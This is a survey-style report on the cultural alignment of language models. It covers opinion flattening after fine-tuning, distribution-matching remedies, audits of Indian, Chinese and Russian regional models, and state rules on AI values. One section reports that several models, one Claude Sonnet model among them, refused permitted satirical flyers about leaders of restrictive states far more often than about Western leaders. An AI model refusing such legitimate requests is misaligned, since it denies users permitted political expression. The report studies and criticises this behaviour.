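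However, Zhang and colleagues set the models to print their single most likely answer every time, so a model that had learned the 50/30/20 split perfectly would still print the top answer for everyone in the group. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, instead let two models tuned with DPO on WVS answers choose at random according to their probabilities. This changed only 3.7% of one model's answers and 7.1% of the other's, and hardly widened their spread. But DPO can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity, as in the earlier 60–40 example, so this result may not hold for SFT. Without the same test on the SFT models, it's unclear how much of their fall in diversity comes from printing only the most likely answer.

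### How varied a good guess should be

The human score of 37.9 is also too high a target for a model that gives one answer per persona. Suppose answers to an unordered question split 50/30/20 in each of two countries. Two people, one from each country, will disagree 62% of the time, even though the countries don't differ. A model that gives the most common answer for both will have a diversity score of 0, and no description of a person's country could help it do better.

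Ziaei estimated how much of the variation in people's answers within 12 countries can be predicted from descriptions of about 60 words. The descriptions mention a person's age, sex, religion, trust in others and position on the two Inglehart and Welzel dimensions. Using the full WVS data, Ziaei grouped people in each country who had matching descriptions and measured how much their answers still differed. The answers of an ideal predictor, which gave the average answer for each description, would have only about 31% of the standard deviation found among people in the same country. The figure was 8% for the importance of family and 47% for whether homosexuality is justifiable.

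This suggests a very rough target for the models in *Aligned but Flattened*. If 31% of the variation among its respondents were predictable, a model that predicted their answers well would have a diversity score of about 12. Real differences between countries would raise that figure, and the study's less detailed personas would lower it. On this estimate, most of the gap between the tuned models and people is variation that no model could have predicted from the persona. Some of the variation in the untuned models was probably noise too, since their answers matched people's less well.

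The rest of the loss looks like a fault. The version of Gemma trained without Americans and Australians scored 0.5 for diversity, so it gave practically the same answers for Nigeria as for New Zealand.

Ziaei's comparison within countries is more precise. The most accurate model in that study, a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on the WVS, showed 11% of the human spread in Nigeria, where an ideal predictor would show 31%. The figures were 16% against 38% in Ethiopia and 25% against 33% in Kenya. In these three countries, the model's answers failed to reflect differences that the descriptions should have revealed. In the other nine, its answers varied more than an ideal predictor's would, and in Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands they varied more than twice as much. This suggests that the model exaggerated the differences between kinds of people.

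The evidence that tuning harms minorities in particular is weaker. Zhang and colleagues looked at the group of Nigerians that the models matched worst. Training without Americans and Australians lowered all six models' alignment with this group, but training on all 14 countries lowered it for three models and raised it for the other three.

Whether uniform answers are a problem also depends on what the model is for. One of Ziaei's questions asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 to 10. The tuned model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. That answer predicts a Kenyan survey badly, but most proposals for a common floor of values would require it when a Kenyan user asks for advice.

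### Generic tuning flattens too

*Aligned but Flattened* can't show whether cultural data is worse than other data in this respect, because its models had already been through generic tuning and it had no comparison group trained on, say, ordinary chat data. Ziaei comes closer by following the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B through several stages to Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from it with openly documented generic tuning. The last row shows the Tülu model from the generic DPO stage after further DPO on WVS answers. A spread of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do within a country. The last column gives the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's, where lower is better.

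| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Generic SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Generic DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| WVS tuning | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Generic SFT cut the overall spread of the model's answers from 1.22 to 0.59, with almost no gain in accuracy. Tuning on the survey cut it from 0.64 to 0.50 and raised accuracy by 8 points. Generic SFT also created a gap between Western and other countries, which survey tuning then widened. The pretrained model's answers varied more than people's do, so some of the spread that generic SFT removed was noise. But generic SFT also moved the answers further from people's, which wouldn't happen if it had removed only noise. Survey tuning then brought the answers closer to people's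 again, even though it reduced their spread.

The pattern differs between model families. For Qwen 3.5 9B, SFT on the survey raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9% and reduced the spread only from 0.73 to 0.68. Afterwards, there was no gap between Western and other countries. This narrowing is much milder than the collapse in *Aligned but Flattened*. Ziaei tested the models on questions they hadn't trained on, while Zhang and colleagues reused the training questions, which may explain part of the difference. The exact figures should be treated with caution because there were only six test questions, all in English.

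Other comparisons support the finding about generic tuning. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, most of which record how people's answers are distributed. The instruction-tuned versions were nearly always further from the right distribution. On opinion surveys from many countries, Gemma 3's divergence from people's answers rose from 0.094 before generic tuning to 0.270 after. *SimBench* (2025) found that pretrained models match people better on questions where opinion is divided, while instruction-tuned models do better where most people agree.

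Differences between societies also shrink in models' answers. The four frontier models that Eriksson and colleagues tested on everyday norms, none of them tuned to a particular culture, showed only 47% to 54% of the variation between societies that the survey found. A community that rejects culture-specific tuning because it flattens opinion would therefore go back to a model that already flattens differences between societies. The missing experiment would tune one pretrained model on equal amounts of generic and cultural data and compare the spread of answers within each country.

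### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suspect that flattening results from how neural networks learn. Training tends to find simple, "low-rank" solutions, which use few independent directions in a model's internal activity. They suggest that pretraining leaves only a narrow space for later changes, in which strong signals such as a majority's view displace weaker ones.

To test this, they examined the neurons in each layer's feed-forward block, which researchers often treat as a store of knowledge. For every question, they listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer, then combined the lists. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons on a model's combined list before tuning were still there afterwards. For most models, the number of new neurons on the list was less than half the size of the original list, and for Qwen 2.5 it was about a quarter. The tuned models therefore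 seem to rely on a smaller and largely different set of neurons.

This is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it. The number of active neurons doesn't measure rank, because a thousand neurons whose activations always rise and fall together form a single direction, while a few dozen independent ones can encode many distinctions. The cause could also run the other way, since a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer may need fewer neurons. The researchers didn't alter the neurons to see whether diversity returned, and they say their analysis isn't a rigorous test of causes. Training on full distributions of answers often works, so fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's opinions.

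### Training on the whole spread of answers

The usual way to represent disagreement within a culture is to replace each single correct answer with the proportions found in a survey. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey results from 46 countries. For each question and country, they trained the model to bring the probabilities it gave to the answer letters closer to the shares of people who chose them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the chat version of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.65 to 0.88 for African countries it hadn't trained on, and from 0.59 to 0.78 on new questions about countries it had trained on.

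Most of that improvement had little to do with culture. When the researchers put a randomly chosen country in the prompt instead of the right one, the tuned Llama averaged 0.786 over all the tests, compared with 0.823 for the right country and 0.613 before tuning. The model had mainly learned what survey results generally look like. This method can restore disagreement within a country, but all the models, tuned or not, still made countries look more alike than they are.

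A community should also ask whether it needs the model at all. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, compared tuned models with the small survey samples used to train them. Averaged over five surveys, the untuned Qwen 3 4B was 0.81 away from the full survey's results, while the small sample alone was 0.135 away. Ordinary training on the sample's proportions brought the model to 0.121, only slightly closer than the sample itself.

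The researchers' own method reached 0.106. It adds a second stage that learns how answers shift when one characteristic of a person changes, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, and uses this to correct the estimates for small groups. They calculate that it needs 53% to 69% less survey data for the same accuracy. But it assumes that each characteristic has the same effect on everyone, regardless of their other characteristics. If moving to a city changes young women's views on elder care but not old men's, the method's estimates could miss that difference.

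*Spectrum Tuning* is the most general of these remedies. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including surveys, ratings and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer from the ones before it. On new datasets, the tuned models matched the target distributions better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Gemma's divergence on the international opinion surveys fell to 0.077. Averaged over all three models, the method worked equally well starting from the instruction-tuned versions, so generic tuning hadn't permanently destroyed the variation.

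#### Rewards and quick fixes

Reinforcement learning can easily make flattening worse. Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each answer according to how common it was among people in the same country, with a reward of 1 for the most common answer. In the 50/30/20 group, the three answers would receive 1, 0.6 and 0.4. A model that matched the group's proportions would average 0.76, while one that always gave the top answer would average 1. The spread of Qwen's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21 with this reward. To teach a model to vary its answers, the reward would have to depend on a whole set of answers rather than on each one separately.

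Ziaei also sent 5% of questions to a second model that hadn't trained on the survey. This raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The loss of accuracy is small, but the added variation comes from a weaker model's different answers, which may not resemble the disagreements among Nigerians.

Asking a model for percentages, which helped in some of the earlier prompting experiments, gave mixed results here. When GPT-4o stated a distribution for each person and a program drew an answer from it, the answers to the wife-beating question became as varied as people's, but those on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, became twice as varied. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. A fall of this size isn't in itself a sign of worse knowledge, because the perfect model in the 50/30/20 example also loses 12 points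 when it answers in proportion.

#### What the remedies cost

The overshoot on family is more important than the lost accuracy, because it shows that a model can also invent disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found the same problem when models were trained on the full split of annotators' judgments. The models matched annotators better on contested comments and worse on unanimous ones, and marked too many comments as contested. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied a method for measuring consensus, borrowed from anthropology, to WVS data from ten countries, and found that some models failed to form a coherent consensus while others severely overstated it.

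Models can lose other abilities too. Sorensen and colleagues' models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests, and often ignored instructions such as "In five words". Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on American opinion surveys. On new questions, the average distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, but its scores on a general knowledge test dropped in almost every subject shown. A copy trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* improved on the knowledge test but began to tell jokes without punchlines.

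Besides multiple-choice questions, Jo asked the model trained on opinion surveys for its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each. Its replies were not discernibly different from the untuned model's. Jo mentions this result only briefly, but it may be the most important one for someone who wants advice. Although this was an informal check on a very small model, it suggests that a model can learn how a community divides over multiple-choice answers and still give the woman the same advice about her father as it did before tuning.

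## Regional models compared with global ones

Training on a survey may not change a model's advice, so people who want advice that fits their community might look for a regional model, one built or adapted for their country or language. Developers often promote these models as culturally aware. The most thorough audit so far found that Indian models matched Indian values and customs no better than global models did. Studies of Chinese and Russian models suggest that a model's home country has little effect on its values, except possibly its political ones.

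### From scratch or on a foreign base

Some developers pretrain a regional model from scratch, as the Indian government-backed project BharatGen did with Param 1. They can choose all the training data, but they have to pay for the full pretraining run and find enough text. Starting from a foreign model with public weights is cheaper. AI Singapore built several versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Developers who start this way may continue pretraining on local text, fine-tune the model on instructions in the local language, or do both.

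An adapted model starts with everything its base model has learned, including facts, stances on contested questions, and habits such as answering a family dilemma with a neutral list of considerations. Later training can change any of these, but a team that trains only for fluent Hindi has no particular reason to change the stances.

### Six Indian models

*Fluent but Foreign* compares six Indian models, ranging from 7 to 24 billion parameters, with six global ones. The company Sarvam built the largest Indian model, Sarvam-M, on a model from the French developer Mistral. The global models are that Mistral model, four smaller models and GPT-4o.

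The researchers first placed the models on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. With no country in the prompt, every Indian model was further from India than the United States is. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20% closer to India, but the Indian ones only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States. With some prompts, Sarvam-M got closer to India than the United States is, but its Mistral base was closer still.

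The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the researchers measured the similarity S between two distributions of answers, where 1 is a perfect match. They then calculated how far a model leaned towards one country:

tilt = (S(model, India) − S(model, US)) / (1 − S(India, US))

On a scale from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian), Sarvam-M's tilt averaged about −0.22. Three of the six Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were close to neutral. Prompts had little effect, shifting the tilt by 0.02 to 0.06 on average.

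The remaining tests covered facts about India (46 questions) and Indian etiquette (29 short scenarios). The table compares four Indian models with the models they were built on. The etiquette scores are for prompts that named only the country, and guessing would score 33% on them.

| Base and Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian facts | Indian etiquette |
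|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |

In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly answered that this is unacceptable, while Sarvam-M consistently answered that it is acceptable.

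#### Closer to Indians, and to everyone else

The opinion columns seem to contradict the paper's conclusion, because all four Indian models matched Indian opinion better than their bases did. Four of the six Indian models also matched it better than Americans did. Americans' average similarity to Indians on these questions was 0.48, a figure kept low because the researchers picked questions on which the two countries differ. So the claim that an average American is a better proxy for Indian values than any Indian model holds on the cultural map, but not on this test.

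This probably doesn't count in the Indian models' favour, though, because a model can score well on similarity without any knowledge of Indian opinion, by spreading its probability evenly across the answers. When Pew asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good", 17% said "very bad" and 19% refused to answer, while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad". A model that gave all five options equal probability would have a similarity of about 0.86 to Indians on this question and 0.53 to Americans. Gajendra and Airavata, which matched Indian opinion well, scored close to chance on etiquette. They may simply have spread their answers more evenly, which would also explain why their similarity to Americans rose.

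#### How strong the other results are

Most of the losses on facts are small. A two-point change is about one of the 46 questions. The researchers' significance tests overstate the certainty of such changes because they treat 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence. Gajendra's 12-point loss is harder to dismiss, and so is Sarvam-M's 26-point loss on etiquette, which equals seven or eight of the 29 scenarios. Even when the prompt stated the relevant norm, Sarvam-M scored 64% and Mistral 78%.

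The researchers also compared the Indian models with the chat versions of their base models, but several of the Indian teams had started from versions without chat training. Some of the Indian models' losses may therefore come from weaker instruction-following rather than from anything specific to India.

Three of the four pairs use models too old and weak for us to learn much about today's regional models. Gajendra and Airavata build on Llama 2, and Aryabhatta builds on the first Gemma. The comparison between Mistral and Sarvam-M is more informative, but it is only one pair. The researchers defend testing small models on the grounds that companies such as Sarvam are using them as prototypes for much larger ones. That's a good reason to test them, but a failure at 7 billion parameters doesn't show that a larger model will fail.

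#### Writing with a regional model

The researchers also had 115 Indians write short texts about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue.

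When told that the user was Indian, Sarvam-M suggested an Indian dish first every time. But its descriptions still read like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". A developer who counted only the names of dishes would have missed this problem.

Essays written with the regional model Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to essays Indians wrote alone than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the analysis doesn't appear to account for each person having written four texts, so the true uncertainty is larger. At most, Sarvam-M had a small advantage in style, and the task didn't test the values expressed in advice.

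### What a model inherits from its base

The results for Indian models fit the idea that an adapted model keeps its base model's values, but they don't establish it. Sarvam-M's similarity to Americans exceeded its similarity to Indians by 0.11, about the same as the 0.10 gap for its base, Mistral. Aryabhatta lost nearly all of the American lean of its base, Gemma, though perhaps only because its answers became less definite. A model could also acquire the same lean from both its base and translated English instructions.

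Christian and colleagues' experiments, in which reward models kept their Gemma or Llama leanings, are better evidence of inheritance. But Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT can change a model's stances considerably, so inheritance isn't inevitable. It probably depends on whether the later training data includes any position on the question.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether two Russian models, A-vibe and T-lite, had kept Qwen's way of representing secular versus religious values. They compared the models with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has the same internal dimensions. For each model, they averaged its internal activity when it chose the more secular option in a dilemma and when it chose the more religious one. The difference between the two averages is a direction that may represent the value. If the Russian models had kept Qwen's representation, their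 directions should be similar to Qwen's, but they were almost unrelated.

The two Russian models' directions did resemble each other on this dimension, with a similarity of 0.30 where chance would give about 0. The researchers couldn't rule out a shared base model as the cause. They also inserted T-lite's direction into Qwen on nine dilemmas where the models disagreed, and Qwen switched to T-lite's choice every time. When they inserted Qwen's direction into T-lite, it switched only once. The representation evidently transfers at least partly between the models, but nine dilemmas can't show whether T-lite inherited it. A model can also inherit a behaviour while representing it differently, so the unrelated directions aren't strong evidence against inheritance.

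### Chinese models with American answers

Chinese companies' models are a stronger test of whether the country of development matters, because these companies have more money and native-language text than most regional developers. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. They used a questionnaire about moral principles and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

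All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, there was no significant difference between the Chinese and American models in how strongly they did so. On the survey questions, the Chinese models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.285, roughly a tenth less than the 0.315 for American models. That comparison excludes five models that refused some of the survey questions.

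Prompts had a slightly larger effect than a model's country of origin. In a separate analysis of the survey questions, using the respondents' language raised a model's similarity to them by 0.042, and giving the model their nationality raised it by 0.038. Models from the respondents' own country were only 0.008 more similar to them. Questions about homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment were among the largest sources of the models' lean toward American answers. Both groups of models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable, and corporal punishment as less justifiable, than Chinese respondents did.

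On the moral questionnaire, Chinese people's average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, perhaps because the Chinese respondents disagreed more among themselves. A model that reproduced the Chinese average exactly would therefore appear to lean slightly toward American answers. But all 20 models leaned further that way than the Chinese average did.

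Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may have trained their models on the outputs of American models, on large amounts of English text, or with methods that reflect American ideas of harm. They say this is speculation, since the companies don't publish their training data.

#### Politics

Their survey questions leave out political systems, where a Chinese developer has the strongest reasons to intervene. *Large Language Models Reflect* (2024) had models describe prominent political figures and found that the moral assessments differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model.

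In a quick check posted on the forum LessWrong, iva asked Qwen 21 questions that are politically sensitive in China, in both English and Chinese, and judged that 19 answers in each language favoured the Chinese Communist Party. GigaChat 3, a Russian model, was asked 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. Only three of its answers in Russian favoured Russia, and none in English did. Claude wrote the questions and helped to analyse the answers, so the exact counts aren't very reliable. Still, the large contrast between the two models suggests that a model's country of origin alone doesn't determine its politics, and that the developer's choices matter a great deal.

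### Russian models

Evidence that home country matters more broadly comes mainly from Russia. In *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, an August report in the Russian magazine *Profil*, Герцен (2026) writes that models absorb the values of the people who train them. According to the report, GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately because their developers align them in Russia.

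*Культурный код искусственного интеллекта* ("The cultural code of artificial intelligence"; Диденко, Балакир and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Skolkovo business school near Moscow, makes several of the same claims and is probably the source. The researchers gave models 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's dimensions. GigaChat and YandexGPT were less competitive, less accepting of unequal power and more focused on the long term than the average American or Chinese model. The researchers found no substantial differences on the remaining dimensions.

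The Russian models can differ from American ones without being closer to Russians' values. The researchers compare the pattern with Scandinavia, whereas Hofstede's own scores put Russia among the countries that most accept unequal power. They see a closer match to Russia in how the two Russian models answered some dilemmas like individualists and others like collectivists, because the economist Alexander Auzan describes Russian society as similarly divided. But one model giving mixed answers across dilemmas is different from a population whose members hold different values. The researchers believe that values enter the models when human annotators choose between answers, but they didn't test this.

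The same team's newer benchmark, *GYROval*, gives less support to the idea of a Russian profile. It has 224 dilemmas about religion, authority and personal autonomy, each with two defensible choices. The second option was the more secular or freedom-minded one in nearly all the dilemmas that the researchers could classify. The eight Russian models chose it 58% to 73% of the time, averaging 66%. The 12 foreign models averaged 67%, and the American ones alone ranged from 55% to 84%, so on this rough measure, Russian origin barely predicts a model's values.

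Didenko and colleagues didn't give the dilemmas to people, so their results can't show which model's answers are closest to Russians' own. They also kept the options in a fixed order, so a model that favours second options would look more secular. Switching to Russian moved scores by only about 0.03, although the team's 2025 study had found that language mattered more than the choice of model. They attribute the difference mainly to the new format, which describes a concrete situation instead of asking for a rating.

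Yandex's Alice AI was near the middle on *GYROval*, at 67%, but Russians themselves may rate it more highly. In a survey by the NAFI research centre, reported in www1.ru's *AI must understand jokes, hints, and the cultural code of Russia* (2026), 71% named it among the services best at handling the Russian cultural context. That question covers humour and turns of phrase as well as values, and people may have named the service they know best.

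### Arabic and Japanese models, and the global frontier

Audits as broad as the Indian one seem to be rare for Southeast Asian, Korean, Japanese and Arabic models. One obstacle is the lack of survey data for the right population. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* had to use Slovaks as a stand-in for Poles when testing a Polish model, on the grounds that Slovakia and Poland have similar histories and religious profiles.

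The preference experiments compare regional and global models only partly, and those comparisons measured knowledge rather than values. Before any cultural tuning, the Arabic model Jais did much worse than a small Qwen model on ARABPREF's multiple-choice questions in Arabic, but the Japanese Swallow models far outscored the foreign models they were built on when tested on CARE.

Global models still make mistakes on difficult local questions. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 103 prompts about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect, then graded answers from three leading models. They gave points for required content and deducted points for errors such as an invented proverb, and the deductions usually exceeded the points given.

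These results sound worse than they are because the prompt writers revised or discarded any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial. The results show that hard cases remain, but not how often an ordinary user in Cairo would meet one. The models did better on Egyptian prompts than on Iraqi ones, but the Egyptian and Iraqi graders may have differed in strictness. No regional model was tested, so an Arabic model might have done better or worse.

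These comparisons still need native speakers, even with automated grading. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable of five AI judges, but its scores differed from human scores by about 10 percentage points on average. The judges did worst on criteria that depend on knowledge native speakers take for granted, which is also where a regional model should have its advantage.

### Why laboratory gains may not reach released models

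The failure of the released Indian models is consistent with the experiments in which Indian preference data moved a model towards Indian values, because the released models were trained differently. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on instructions machine-translated from English, with little text by native speakers. One of the native sources was only 6,000 Hindi how-to articles. Abdoli and colleagues cite a similar criticism of many Arabic models.

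Translating an answer changes its language but not its advice. If the advice in an English example is for a woman to put her own wellbeing first when her father grows frail, the Hindi version contains the same advice. Since supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to strongly influence a model's stances, training on thousands of such examples could teach a model to give American advice in fluent Hindi.

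Developers also tend to judge regional models on language tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions. A team can therefore meet all its targets without anyone checking what the model says about marriage or elder care. The experiments with native preferences instead trained directly for cultural fit and then measured it, often with test questions much like the training ones, so some of their gains might also have disappeared on the tests in *Fluent but Foreign*.

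A weak base model limits what either approach can achieve, as the CARE experiments showed with small models. Regional teams often have to choose a base model they can afford to train and run. By the time they release the adapted version, a newer global model may outperform it even on local knowledge.

*Fluent but Foreign* argues that the main bottleneck is the shortage of text by local people, above all in pretraining. The Swallow results support this for knowledge. But the shortage can't fully explain the models' values, because Chinese developers have an enormous amount of Chinese text and their models still answer moral questions more like Americans. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion. Developers who want a model to hold local values probably have to train for them explicitly, whichever base model they start from.

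## The risk of fragmentation between communities

If developers train explicitly for local values, people in different countries will get different answers to the same question, which is often the purpose. The differences become dangerous when users lose a protection that people elsewhere have, when a government decides what the local values are, or when the answers differ on matters of fact. Critics also worry that companies can't test so many versions for safety, and that people will have less common ground. The evidence is strongest for unequal protection and state influence, but much of it comes from models that weren't tuned to a particular community, so keeping one global model wouldn't avoid either problem.

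### Unequal protection for the same request

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. The testers wrote every prompt in English and sent it from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply.

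One Claude Sonnet model wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, sometimes writing that it doesn't produce such material about any political leader.

The averages hide large differences between models. That Claude model refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. But GPT-5.2 refused both about equally often (23% and 24%), and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Training on the world's text evidently doesn't have to produce unequal treatment.

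Speech laws can't be the whole explanation either, because Taiwan protects political speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Ten places are too few to separate the effect of a country's laws from the effect of, say, how often its leaders appear in English-language satire.

The stated reason for some of the models' refusals was safety. A flyer mocking the Thai king can send its author to prison, so a warning would be sensible. A refusal goes much further than a warning, and it applies equally to a Thai exile in Sydney. A model tuned to Thai norms might refuse even more often, perhaps with the approval of most Thais. But the people who need free speech protections are the ones who disagree with the majority or the government.

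### Does a human rights floor hold?

Human rights are an obvious candidate for a common floor, the set of limits that would apply to a model everywhere. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly eleven models endorse restrictions on these rights. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. They cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each at two levels of severity and in three settings (normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster). Translations into seven other languages brought the total to 1,152. The models wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

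Most models endorsed the restrictions clearly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The increases over English were smaller in Romanian, Russian, Arabic and Zulu. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, varied most across languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average scores under these two personas differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest score (2.27), but it endorsed nearly every restriction when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. It was also harder to steer in English than in the other languages tested, which suggests that its safety training didn't fully carry over to those languages.

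A floor has to hold in every language and even when the deployer's instructions conflict with it. By that standard, most of these models don't have one, and Gemma's result shows that a reassuring default score is weak evidence of one. The personas represent political attitudes rather than cultures, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer told a model to answer as an Indian or a Chinese person.

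A model can reasonably endorse some restrictions on rights, such as limiting freedom of movement to evacuate a flooded district, so the scores don't count violations of human rights. The models did accept more restrictions after natural disasters than during civil unrest. The comparison between languages is more informative, because a restriction shouldn't become more acceptable when someone describes it in Hindi.

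Translation could explain part of that difference. Samway and colleagues translated the scenarios with Google Translate and translated the answers back into English before rating them, so errors could enter at both steps. They checked the scenarios by translating them back and found that the meaning mostly survived, though this was less certain for Zulu. The ratings are also imprecise. Two people who rated 100 answers gave the same score only 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point 95% of the time.

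The scenarios are synthetic, and each involves "the government" restricting a right of "people" in general. Real disputes usually concern a particular group, such as a religious minority, and local attitudes are likely to matter most in those cases. The test also leaves out pressure from private individuals. A model could reject every restriction by a government and still tell the woman in the care-home example that she has no choice but to obey her relatives.

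### When a state defines the culture

China is an example of a government setting a model's values. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The order introducing the rules bears the names of the heads of seven government bodies and sets 15 August 2023 as the start date.

Under Article 4, these services must uphold "core socialist values", which the Communist Party defines. They may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause bans promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, and the next one requires developers to prevent discrimination based on sex, age, belief and other characteristics. The list therefore combines limits that almost any community would accept with protections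 for the state. Anyone negotiating minimum standards shared across communities would have to consider such a list item by item.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes the approval process. Before launch, a company submits 2,000 test questions. The model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration.

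#### How closely Chinese models follow the official line

Chinese models nevertheless differ widely in how far they follow official positions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) reports a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models, and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to 1 (most). DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max scored as the most pro-China. MiMo V2.6 Pro, also Chinese, ranked among the American and European models, and the Korean model Solar Pro 4 ranked as more pro-China than four of the Chinese ones. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered that it does and that the violations are extensively documented.

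Uneven enforcement may explain some of this variation. In a note to its translation of China's national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the American research centre CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did. They more often endorsed the official position, which a user may find harder to notice than a refusal. The scores warrant some caution because an answer counts as pro-China if it describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, even though a positive description can be accurate. Results also changed, sometimes substantially, when the testers required a yes or no answer.

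The same model can take different political positions with different users, depending on the language they write in and the company that runs it. Most of the models tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company had deployed it generally made it less pro-China.

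#### Effects outside China

China's rules may also affect answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. On the ten most affected topics, such as the treatment of political opposition, content about China replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Mandarin. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5's answer soon shifted to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

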